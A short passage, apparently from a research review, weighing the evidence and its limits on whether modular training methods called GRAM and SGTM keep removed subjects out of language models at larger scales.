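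The evidence on scale is encouraging but incomplete. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM closely matched filtering at every size, and larger models were relatively worse at the removed subjects. However, the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and their relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, while SGTM withstood 92 million. The SGTM and GRAM experiments also measured how well models predict text, which only indirectly measures what someone could do with them. Jin and colleagues tested knowledge directly in much larger models, but they moved an existing ability, so their results don't show how well a large model would keep abilities apart if it were trained with separate modules from the start.
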